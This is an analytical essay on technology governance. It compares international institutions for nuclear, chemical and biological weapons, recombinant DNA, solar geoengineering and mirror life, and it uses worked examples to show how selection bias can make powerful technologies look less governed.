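The World Economic Forum also publishes an annual list of ten promising technologies, and in 2025 it began to rate how ready the world was for each. In *Top 10 Emerging Technologies of 2025* (2025), experts scored five kinds of readiness on a four-point scale from "no readiness" to "high readiness". One of the five is policy, which covers regulatory frameworks, international alignment and trade barriers.

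These ratings concern how easily a technology can grow, so they do not supply the measure that the 2016 survey lacked. A government could raise a technology's policy readiness by removing a safety test. A low score for policy can mean too many rules or too few, and *How our Top 10 Emerging Technologies are chosen* (Sarkar and Thomas, 2025) describes obstacles of both kinds. Structural battery composites, which store electricity and also serve as the body of a car or aircraft, still face regulatory hurdles. Engineered living therapeutics, which are modified microbes that make medicine inside the patient, lack some of the frameworks that health authorities need to judge their safety.

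The World Economic Forum's *Top 10 Emerging Technologies of 2026* (2026) discusses regulation in prose and gives no such ratings, but its descriptions show how much the rules differ among technologies at a similar stage. Lattice-based cryptography, a form of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, has had American standards since 2024. The European Union wants public systems to begin switching to quantum-safe encryption in 2026, and the US National Security Agency requires it in new national security systems by January 2027. World models are AI systems that learn from video and sensors how physical surroundings behave. Companies are already deploying them, but the audit frameworks, liability standards and benchmarks are unfinished.

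Other items on the list fall in between. California's energy code requires cool roofs on most commercial and high-rise buildings, but most building codes elsewhere make no allowance for materials that cool a building by radiating heat into space. Precision fermentation, in which modified microbes make food proteins and other substances, has fairly clear rules in the United States and the EU but fragmented ones elsewhere. These differences would be smaller if newness alone determined how much governance a technology had.

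Unfinished rules also have opposite effects in different industries. Exosomes are tiny packets that cells use to send each other proteins and genetic material, and researchers hope to load them with drugs. American and European regulators class exosome therapies as biological medicines, but the approval framework is still incomplete. No such therapy had American approval by late 2025, so patients could get one only in a trial. In medicine, a gap in the rules tends to keep a product off the market. A world model generally needs no licence before a factory can use it, so a similar gap leaves the company free to proceed. Counting both technologies as "lacking a framework" would hide that the public is much better protected from exosome therapies than from world models.

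Neither annual list can be used to test whether more powerful technologies have weaker governance, because potential for harm counts for almost nothing in their scoring. For 2026, the World Economic Forum gave each shortlisted technology an impact score from 1 to 5, which rose with the number of large social problems the technology might help to solve. The potential to cause a problem, such as a famine, did not raise the score.

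### International institutions today

The table gives a more direct comparison, showing the governance that exists for seven technologies often raised in discussions of catastrophic or society-wide effects. Mirror life means organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life, and nobody has made one yet. Neurotechnology covers devices that read or alter brain activity. All staff numbers and budgets are round figures except the OPCW's budget.

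| Technology | Binding treaty | Standing international body | Routine international inspections | Budget and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Non-Proliferation Treaty | IAEA | Yes | Over €400 million a year; about 2,500 staff |
| Chemical weapons | Chemical Weapons Convention | OPCW | Yes | €82.9 million for 2026; about 500 staff |
| Biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention | Only a support unit in the UN's disarmament office | No | A few million dollars a year at most; about four staff |
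| Frontier AI | None worldwide | A UN scientific panel, which reviews evidence and has no power over companies | No | No international budget for oversight |
| Solar geoengineering | None of its own | None | No | None |
| Neurotechnology | None; a UNESCO recommendation of 2025 is not binding | None | No | None |
| Mirror life | None on research; the Biological Weapons Convention bans it as a weapon | None | No | None |

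Nuclear technology has the strongest institutions of the technologies compared here and a potential impact as large as any, so in this row power and governance go together. But the IAEA spends only somewhat more than a third of its budget on checking that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The rest pays for other work, including nuclear safety, medicine and farming. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers may keep their arsenals. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Together the nuclear-armed states hold roughly 12,000 warheads, and the IAEA has no mandate to reduce that number. These warheads, which could kill hundreds of millions of people, are less well governed than civil nuclear material.

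Chemical weapons also have a treaty, an organisation and inspectors. The programme adopted by the organisation's members allocates €33.2 million to verification in 2026, or 40 percent of the budget (OPCW, 2025). Planned industry inspections rise by 15 percent from 2026 to 2027, while verification funding rises by 3 percent. Thirty-two member states were behind on their contributions when the budget passed, and late payments leave the organisation drawing on reserves to pay its bills. Despite these problems, the organisation has operated for decades, while several of the other technologies in the table have no institution to fund.

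The worst biological attack could be far worse than the worst chemical one, because a contagious pathogen, unlike poison gas, can spread from the people it first reaches to the rest of the world. Yet the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors and hardly any staff, and much of the practical help that countries receive in carrying it out depends on donations. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reports that the European Union has given over €14 million to support the treaty since 2006. That is about a sixth of what the OPCW plans to spend in 2026 alone.

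States have been trying to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention through a working group. The group's ninth session ended on 21 August with only a brief procedural report, according to *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) by the monitoring project CBW Events. A week later, the draft of the group's main report was on its seventh revision. UNODA has scheduled the tenth session for 7 to 11 December 2026.

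Weak institutions do not always lead to bad results. CBW Events (2026) acknowledges that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks an institutional structure and formal verification, but points out that biological weapons did not become as widespread as many commentators had feared. The ban may have helped by making such weapons shameful, and armies may also have had little use for a weapon that could infect their own soldiers. However, the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years after joining, and without inspectors other countries could do the same with little fear of discovery.

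Almost all binding rules on frontier AI are national or regional. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and the European Commission has an office to supervise them. No international body has the right to inspect a company's data centre. How well this governance matches AI's potential impact depends on forecasts about future systems, which are more disputed than the effects of a nuclear weapon.

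No dedicated body governs solar geoengineering, and the treaties that partly cover it leave large gaps. Mirror life has even less governance. Scientists have warned that mirror bacteria might evade the defences of people, animals and plants, which would make their potential impact enormous. Both technologies therefore have weak institutions relative to their potential impact, although no one has yet built a fleet to spray particles into the atmosphere or created a mirror organism.

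The neurotechnology row most clearly shows the danger of looking only at international bodies. A company cannot normally sell a brain implant in the United States or Europe without satisfying medical regulators, who can demand trials and order recalls. Governance of implants is quite strong, but national. Consumer headsets that record brain signals often face looser rules because their makers sell them for relaxation or games. National governance may be enough when a faulty device injures its user, but it is less useful against a pathogen or a change in the world's rainfall, which cross borders regardless of what neighbouring countries have agreed.

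Suppose we call a technology powerful if its misuse or failure could kill many millions of people or alter conditions across the planet, and call its governance strong if a standing body carries out routine inspections. On a generous reading of the forecasts, the powerful technologies are nuclear technology, biological weapons, frontier AI, solar geoengineering and mirror life. Four of these five (80 percent) have weak governance, compared with one of the other two technologies (50 percent), which seems to support the claim that the most powerful technologies are the least governed.

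Chemical weapons could also be classed as powerful, because large arsenals could kill a very large number of people. Governance would then be weak for four of the six powerful technologies, or 67 percent, and for the only remaining minor technology, neurotechnology. This one debatable classification reverses the relation. Splitting nuclear technology into civil material and warheads would change the figures again. Seven technologies, chosen because people already worry about them, are too few to support a general rule.

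### Leaving out the successes

A bigger sample would not help if people choose it badly. Suppose there are 50 powerful technologies and 50 minor ones. In each group, 25 have strong governance and 25 have weak governance, so a technology has a 50 percent chance of weak governance whether it is powerful or not.

A researcher studying current problems then leaves out the 25 powerful technologies with strong governance, calling them mature. The remaining 75 include 25 powerful technologies, all with weak governance, and 50 minor ones, half of which still have weak governance. This exclusion alone raises the correlation between power and weak governance from 0 to 0.5.

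The pattern can look convincing even if the researcher overlooks only some of the well-run technologies. If they miss 15 of the 25, weak governance affects 25 of the remaining 35 powerful technologies, or 71 percent.

Discussions of governance gaps can leave out well-governed technologies. Articles on the subject seldom mention airliners and vaccines, in part because regulators have made them safe enough to attract little attention. The Forum's 2016 list of 12 technologies was limited to emerging ones, which excluded nuclear and chemical weapons. It contained no powerful technology with a strong international inspectorate, however many existed elsewhere.

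The direction of the error depends on which technologies are left out. Suppose a journalist covers every technology except minor ones with good rules, which aren't newsworthy. This removes a different group of 25 from the imaginary 100. Among the technologies covered, half of the powerful ones and all of the minor ones have weak governance, so a reader would conclude that power brings better governance.

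The World Economic Forum's annual lists can't show whether powerful technologies are governed less than minor ones, because they select for both novelty and impact. For 2025, the Forum started with more than 250 nominations and removed technologies that had appeared in earlier editions or were already in widespread use. It also required potential for significant benefit to society and the economy. The novelty rule tends to remove technologies that have had time to acquire rules, and the impact rule removes minor ones. If both rules worked perfectly on the imaginary 100 technologies, and every well-governed technology was an old one, only the 25 powerful and weakly governed technologies would be left. It would be true that every selected technology was powerful and weakly governed, but there would be no minor technologies to compare them with.

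Real selection is less tidy, since lattice-based cryptography made the 2026 list when it already had standards and deadlines. Old technologies can also be listed again in a new form. Sarkar and Thomas note that mRNA vaccine platforms were on the 2017 list, and personalised mRNA cancer vaccines are on the 2026 list. But CRISPR gene editing, which the Forum listed in 2015, cannot simply be listed again in the same form now that regulators have had a decade to deal with it.

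The 2026 method also excluded technologies that remain theoretical. Language models, instructed to name only realistic and applicable technologies, produced more than 1,200 nominations, which Forum staff and topic experts helped cut to about 80. Researchers reduced these to 20 before an advisory council voted. Mirror life would probably not have been nominated. Excluding theoretical technologies is reasonable for a list meant to guide investors, but it removes some of the cases people have in mind when they say that the most powerful technologies have the weakest institutions.

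### Scoring old and new technologies differently

The same pattern can appear even if nobody leaves anything out, because people tend to judge an old technology by the harm it still does after decades of rules, and a new one by the worst it might do.

Suppose that, of the same 100 technologies, the 50 with strong governance are old and the 50 with weak governance are new. Powerful technologies have a potential impact of 80, minor ones have a potential impact of 20, and strong governance removes 90 percent of the risk. If a researcher scores the old technologies by residual risk and the new ones by potential impact, the powerful old technologies get 8 and the minor old ones get 2, while the new ones get 80 and 20.

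The old powerful technologies now seem less important than the new minor ones. Anyone who calls a score above 50 "powerful" will find 25 such technologies, all with weak governance. The other 75 include the 25 old technologies whose power the scoring has hidden.

| Method | Technologies counted as powerful | Share with weak governance | Technologies counted as minor | Share with weak governance |
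|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100, scored by potential impact | 50 | 50% | 50 | 50% |
| Powerful, well-governed technologies left out | 25 | 100% | 50 | 50% |
| Old technologies scored by residual risk, new ones by potential impact | 25 | 100% | 75 | 33% |

The mixed scoring produces an even stronger correlation, about 0.58, than leaving out the successes does. It is also harder to notice, because the sample is complete and each score seems sensible on its own. Few people would object to a low score for a disease that vaccines have nearly eliminated, or to a high score for an AI system that might help someone design a pathogen, but the two scores shouldn't be treated as the same measure.

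To score chemical weapons and frontier AI consistently on potential impact, a researcher would have to estimate what states might do with nerve agents if the treaty and the inspectors disappeared. Both that estimate and any estimate of what AI might do without further rules are guesses about hypothetical conditions, but history offers at least some evidence on the use of poison gas.

Another approach is to compare technologies at the same age, because comparing today's IAEA with the institutions for a five-year-old technology mixes the effect of power with the effect of time. Nuclear weapons were five years old in 1950, and the IAEA did not open until 1957. A study in 1950 would have found that the most powerful weapon in the world had no inspectorate, and its author might have concluded that the most powerful technologies are the least governed.

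### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison has to keep technologies in its sample as they mature. A researcher could take one of the Forum's old lists, such as the one from 2015, and record what rules each technology has acquired since. The Forum screened all of them for potential benefit, so the researcher would also need to add minor technologies of the same age, perhaps by drawing patents at random.

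The sample would also have to be large. If 80 percent of powerful technologies and 50 percent of minor ones were weakly governed, a study would need close to 40 technologies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. There may not be 40 technologies that could kill millions of people or change the climate. A looser definition of "powerful" would add cases, but many of them would be technologies that nobody making the claim had in mind.

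For now, comparisons between similar technologies are probably more informative than rankings. Chemical and biological weapons make the best pair in the table. Both are old and illegal, and states have treated them as closely related since the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war. The chemical convention, in force since 1997, has had inspectors from the start, while the biological convention, in force since 1975, still has none. Newness cannot explain this difference, and the contrast does not depend on leaving out successes or scoring the two by different standards. The weapon with the greater potential to spread has the weaker institution. But this is only one pair, and the two weapons differ in other ways that affect inspection. Filling an arsenal with nerve agent takes tonnes of precursor chemicals, whereas a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a small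 sample, with equipment that vaccine makers also use.

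## Which dangerous technologies did get strong institutions, and how?

States banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in the same protocol, but only chemical weapons later became subject to inspection. Comparing their histories with those of nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA (the joining of genes from different organisms), solar geoengineering and mirror life may help explain why some dangerous technologies acquire strong institutions. The comparison covers how long binding rules took, what prompted them, who bore the costs, whether anyone could check compliance, and what still fails.

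### Nuclear weapons

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two more on Japan the following month. By January 1946 six countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, had agreed that the new United Nations should set up a commission on atomic energy. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) points out that they were already late, because the bomb existed and many countries did not want to give up the legal option of building one.

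In June 1946 the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. The plan's designers did not trust inspection alone, because the same plants could serve peaceful and military ends. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the authority was running, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment for a country that broke the rules.

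The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, in which all bombs would be banned and destroyed before controls were set up. The Americans would then have given up their monopoly without being able to check what the Soviet Union was doing. Baruch's order would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the American monopoly lasted. The commission backed the Baruch Plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

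President Eisenhower proposed the far more modest IAEA in 1953, and it opened in 1957. It promoted peaceful nuclear technology and inspected what states agreed to let it inspect, but it owned no mines or plants. Its inspections became much more important with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima. By then Britain, France and China had the bomb too, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both superpowers. The superpowers drafted much of the treaty together because neither wanted a world with twenty or thirty nuclear powers.

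The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty placed most of its obligations on countries without nuclear weapons. They gave up the right to build them and accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five recognised nuclear powers would negotiate on disarmament. Those five kept their weapons, so the countries best able to block the treaty had to give up the least.

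Inspectors could check compliance because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, expensive plants. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as about enough for a first bomb. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with the material there, and install cameras and seals. This works only at sites they know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. A model agreement of 1997 gives inspectors wider access, but each state decides whether to accept it.

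The treaty's commitments to nonproliferation and disarmament are both under strain. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Its expiry makes the promise of disarmament harder to believe for countries that gave up the bomb in exchange for it.

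### Chemical weapons

The first rule on poison gas predated the weapon but did not prevent its use. In a declaration of 1899, Germany and other powers renounced projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it, a method the declaration's wording did not cover because it used no projectiles. Other armies then began using gas too, and it killed roughly 90,000 people in the war.

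The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but left states free to make and store it. Many states joined on the condition that they could retaliate in kind. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, both against opponents who could not retaliate with gas.

A ban on possession took much longer, coming into force only in 1997, 82 years after the gas attack at Ypres. Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian troops in the 1980s, and on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, drew attention to the lack of a ban but did not produce a treaty on their own. The Soviet Union had long resisted inspections on its soil and accepted them only in 1987, as the Cold War was winding down. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and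 took effect four years later.

States with chemical arsenals bore most of the burden. The United States spent tens of billions of dollars and more than thirty years destroying its stockpile. The military loss was smaller, since modern troops carry protective gear and commanders had never found gas easy to control. Chemical companies had to declare what they made and let inspectors in. The main American trade association nevertheless helped test inspection methods and lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty, partly because countries in the treaty restrict trade in certain chemicals with those outside it, so American firms would have lost exports if the United States had stayed out.

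The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists according to their danger and their civilian uses. The first includes nerve agents, and the third includes phosgene, a battlefield gas in the First World War that is now used to make plastics. For chemicals with fewer peaceful uses, smaller quantities trigger declaration and inspection. Any member can also demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member country, though none did so in the convention's first quarter-century. The accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and the accused could demand inspections in return.

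Syria's hidden stocks and the use of gas on the Ukrainian front are failures of a system that otherwise works. Syria joined the treaty only because the United States threatened air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013. The treaty had by then been in force for sixteen years.

### Biological weapons

Diplomats negotiated a ban on biological weapons separately from one on chemical weapons because it looked easier to achieve. Britain proposed this in 1968, when talks on a joint ban had stalled, partly because several armies still valued gas. The following year President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. Officials had concluded that biological weapons added little to the power of a country with nuclear weapons and might give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten it. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975,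 about 35 years after the Japanese army began spreading plague in China.

States that accepted the ban on biological weapons gave up little they thought they needed, and they did not agree to inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, but a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth within a year but had no right to inspect the plant, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's role only in 1992.

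CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes the most serious attempt to fix this, the negotiations on a binding protocol that ran from the 1990s to 2001. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats and could expose commercial and defence secrets. Both objections have some force. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters, and a cheat can destroy a culture in hours, whereas traces of enriched uranium are very hard to remove.

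A review conference set up the present Working Group in 2022. The group covers seven subjects, including verification, and has to recommend how to set up two new mechanisms, one to review scientific developments and one to help members with peaceful uses of biology. It decides by consensus. Most delegations support the draft report, but Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions.

By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text formally or informally, according to CBW Events. But agreement on single paragraphs lapses if the whole report fails, and the remaining text contains some of the hardest disputes. The agreed passages on verification are mostly about what future discussions might cover, so even adopting the full report would not start any inspections. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference,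 warned that without a deal the whole process "risks imploding". Some delegates have privately begun to wonder whether the Geneva Protocol would be a better place to work on investigating alleged attacks.

The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, with five working days to finish. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told delegates that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks a permanent body to assess new science (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The delegates' report will go to a review conference in 2027. The task has also grown since 1975. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must cover threats to farming and equipment as well as those that AI makes worse.

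### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA research had rules within four years of the first experiments, and no accident prompted them. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from two viruses, one of which could cause tumours in animals. Berg had planned to put such DNA into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but held back when colleagues objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would insert genes from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

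About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They decided that most recombinant DNA research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976. According to ORF Middle East, a think tank, Asilomar also influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories use worldwide.

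The NIH could enforce the guidelines without a law because it funded much of American biology and could withdraw the money. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, lost several grants and his position as department chair after he tried recombinant DNA on patients in Italy and Israel in 1980 without proper approval. Companies and researchers without federal money could ignore the guidelines, though most companies said they followed them. The burden was modest, with some months of delay and a need for better laboratories for the riskier work. The NIH began to relax the rules within three years, as experiments continued without the feared harm.

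Critics, including the historian of science Susan Wright, object that the scientists at Asilomar framed the question too narrowly. The meeting dealt with how to do the experiments safely, but the organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, and the public had almost no part in it. When Harvard planned a laboratory for riskier work in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted such experiments for several months. A panel of residents without expertise in the field studied the matter and let the work go ahead with extra conditions, which weakens the argument that only specialists could judge it.

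The narrow agenda probably helped the scientists agree in four days, but it left out the most dangerous use of the technique, biological weapons. The Soviet weapons programme, which American grant conditions could not restrict, later used genetic engineering to make antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

### Solar geoengineering

Governments have had decades of warning about solar geoengineering, but there is still no institution to govern it. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko suggested in 1974 that aircraft could cool the Earth by releasing sulphur in the stratosphere. The idea remained marginal in science until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, called for research into it because governments were doing so little about emissions.

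The Environmental Modification Convention, the one binding treaty written to control deliberate changes to the environment, came about because of the Vietnam War. From 1967 to 1972 the United States seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. States negotiated the convention after journalists and senators exposed the programme, and it took effect in 1978. It covers only hostile uses because the negotiators were responding to the use of rain as a weapon.

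Local opposition has since done more than international law to stop outdoor tests. Researchers cancelled a British test of spraying equipment in 2012, amid a patent dispute and a lack of rules for such work. A Harvard team called off a balloon flight in Sweden in 2021 after objections from Saami reindeer herders and environmental groups. Mexico announced a ban on experiments in January 2023, after an American start-up said it had released sulphur dioxide from balloons there.

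Compliance would be easier to check for large-scale solar geoengineering than for biological weapons, because cooling the planet would take thousands of flights and satellites can measure particles in the stratosphere. A small test could escape notice, as the Mexican release did until the company announced it. Disagreement among states about what a rule should achieve is a bigger obstacle. Almost nobody defends a right to use nerve gas, but some governments may come to want cooling as heat worsens. A ban would take that option away from them, while a system for approving use would expose other countries to changes in rainfall that they never accepted.

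### Mirror life

People have the chance to set rules for mirror life before this dangerous technology exists. Many biological molecules can come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their DNA from right-handed parts and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because every major molecule would have to flip at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

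The danger is that immune systems, which detect bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, might not recognise mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which mirror proteins resisted the breakdown that normally helps the body to recognise an invader, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones. Mirror bacteria would struggle to eat many common foods, but some nutrients are identical to their mirror images and would feed them just as well. Mirror bacteria might therefore grow inside people, animals and plants, and meet few natural enemies outside them.

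Some of the 38 scientists behind that article had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most were sceptical of the danger at first. The group concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence showed them to be safe. They also rejected the solution from Asilomar, because a mirror bacterium made to depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature might evolve to survive without it, and someone else could remove the safeguard fairly easily. An escape of mirror bacteria could be irreversible, whereas an escape of the bacteria discussed in 1975 would probably have done limited harm.

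Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, recounts that scientists were already warning about mirror organisms in 1992. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation nevertheless awarded $4 million to a team that aimed to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related work. A geneticist who had worked on mirror cells writes in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the team lacked the expertise to see the ecological and medical dangers and received no warning from the system. The geneticist thinks scientists did regulate themselves in the end but were lucky to catch the problem in time.

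### From a warning to rules

Support for restraint grew quickly after 2024. Participants in a 2025 anniversary meeting at Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Cuéllar and colleagues report that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings. Several American funders said they would not fund attempts to create mirror life. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that laboratories had already built several of the parts needed for mirror life, and that further progress could let more people try to create it, according to Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026).

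None of these statements is binding. By February 2026 there was still no moratorium, and Britain's main research funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* describes an international group that is drafting recommendations for governments, whose leaders include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese research institute in Shenzhen.

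There is probably time to do better. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. Cuéllar and colleagues think a determined effort costing $500 million to $1 billion could shorten that time. A Think Global Health article says its writers know of no scientist who still has the long-term goal of making mirror life.

Scientists agree much less about limits on other research. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, so drugs made from them might last longer. Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on most work on these molecules. The hard case is a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. It could make mirror drugs cheaper to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert whom Ireland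 interviewed, would prefer that nobody made a mirror ribosome but could accept one if nobody ever put it into a cell.

Participants raised wider doubts at a US National Academies workshop in September 2025, according to the Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). One said that significant evidence for judging the threat is missing, and another that it is too early to choose measures to reduce the risk. A third suggested that natural barriers may limit progress towards a self-replicating mirror organism. Nobody has tested how an immune system would respond to a whole mirror bacterium, and doing so would require making one. Experiments on mirror molecules could still narrow the disagreement, and Fady's organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has listed questions for researchers to test.

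The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports a poll of people from the professions that would carry out or oversee mirror-life research. When asked about prohibiting research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms, 27 percent were in favour, 31 percent against and 42 percent unsure. Yet 80 percent thought that governments should already be considering regulation.

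A RAND scientist argues in Issues in Science and Technology for stricter limits, which would stop research well short of a mirror cell. The scientist's reasoning is that someone who wanted to cause a catastrophe could not do all the basic research alone, but could finish it if legitimate laboratories had done most of it. The scientist accepts that a wide safety margin would sacrifice some useful science. Whether that sacrifice is justified depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and the workshop participants could not agree on that.

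*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), published by the American research institute RAND, argues that governments cannot wait and adjust their policies as the technology develops, because there are few reliable early signs and it may be too late to act once someone succeeds. It recommends that the United States work with China first, share its research openly, and promise never to create mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying. Secrecy or accusations, it argues, could start a race to create mirror life. If the paper is right that mirror bacteria would be uncontrollable, the United States would give up little by making this promise, since using them against a rival that had them would also kill Americans.

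RAND followed this in August 2026 with work on mirror biology research more generally. According to a summary reproduced in Society Speaks' *Mirror Biology Research* (2026), RAND's researchers think the most pressing gap is the lack of a concerted effort to govern a problem people already recognise, and they offer a preliminary framework for closing it. Seven years passed between the nuclear commission's fruitless vote and the first proposal for the IAEA, which suggests that people can recognise a problem for a long time without creating an institution to govern it.

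### What the successes have in common

The dates in the table depend on what counts as the first capability and the first serious rule. For example, treating the Geneva Protocol as the first serious rule on chemical weapons would cut the gap from 82 years to 10.

| Technology | From capability to binding rules | What set the rules off | Who bore the costs | Can anyone check? | What still fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
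| Nuclear weapons | 1945 to 1970 | Hiroshima, then fear that more states would get the bomb | Mainly states without the bomb | Yes, at known sites | Secret sites; existing arsenals |
| Chemical weapons | 1915 to 1997 | Use in war, then the end of the Cold War | States with stockpiles; chemical companies | Largely | Hidden stocks; continued use |
| Biological weapons | About 1940 to 1975 | A judgement that they had little military value | Almost nobody | Hardly | No inspectors |
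| Recombinant DNA | 1972 to 1976, for research with NIH money | Scientists' own warning | Researchers | Yes, through grants | Work outside the funder's reach |
| Solar geoengineering | No rules of its own for peaceful use | Cloud seeding in war led to a ban on hostile use | Nobody yet | Large programmes, yes; small tests, hardly | No agreed aim |
| Mirror life | No organism and no dedicated rules yet | Scientists' warning has led to voluntary limits | Few people so far | Funding, partly; secret work, hardly | No moratorium; no agreed limit on research |

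Nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and recombinant DNA ended up with the most effective governance. In all three cases, those who could block the rules came to think they would lose little by accepting them. The superpowers kept their nuclear weapons, armies gave up a weapon they could do without, and biologists resumed their research. The failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan supports this explanation because the plan concerned the same technology as the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Plutonium was no harder to count in 1946 than in 1968, but the Soviet Union had far more to lose from the earlier plan.

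States gave up little by banning biological weapons, yet they created no inspectorate for the ban. The technologies that did get strong institutions also involved something outsiders could count or withhold, such as bomb material, precursor chemicals or grant money. Even that is not always enough, since geoengineering has no strong institution although a large programme would be easy to see. Disasters seem to matter less than people often suppose. Recombinant DNA got its rules without one, while states could legally stockpile poison gas for most of the twentieth century, even though it had killed tens of thousands of people by 1918.

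On this reading, mirror life has better prospects for strong governance than its lack of rules suggests. Few people expect much benefit from a mirror organism, so a ban would give up little, and public funders can refuse the money needed to make one. NTI's *Mirror Life Threats* proposes that suppliers of critical materials also screen their customers. These controls would work much as the NIH's did, and would be similarly weak against a state that funds its own secret laboratory. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports on a possible way to detect mirror life, which could help expose a violation, but finding the organism in the wild would probably be too late to prevent the harm.

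Six cases can suggest these explanations but cannot establish them. Suppose three of the six are successes, and some irrelevant condition is also present in three. There are 20 ways to pick three cases from six, so the condition has a 1 in 20 chance of being present in exactly the three successes. Someone who checks ten such conditions, all independent of one another, has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one perfect match, and historians can think of far more than ten.

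The cases are not independent either. The negotiators of the chemical treaty could learn from the IAEA, and the scientists worried about mirror life deliberately returned to Asilomar. It is also debatable which cases count as successes. If the biological weapons ban is a success because such weapons have spread so little, then a ban can succeed with almost no means of verifying compliance.

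## Within AI, do the gravest risks have the weakest governance?

Nuclear weapons, poison gas and mirror bacteria differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much the size of each danger has affected its governance. Risks within AI are easier to compare because they come from one industry, at one time, and mostly under the same governments. Researchers have also measured both severity and governance for the same 24 kinds of AI risk, listed in the MIT AI Risk Repository. One team asked experts how much harm each risk could do, and another, with some of the same members, counted the governance documents that deal with it.

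### How grave is each risk?

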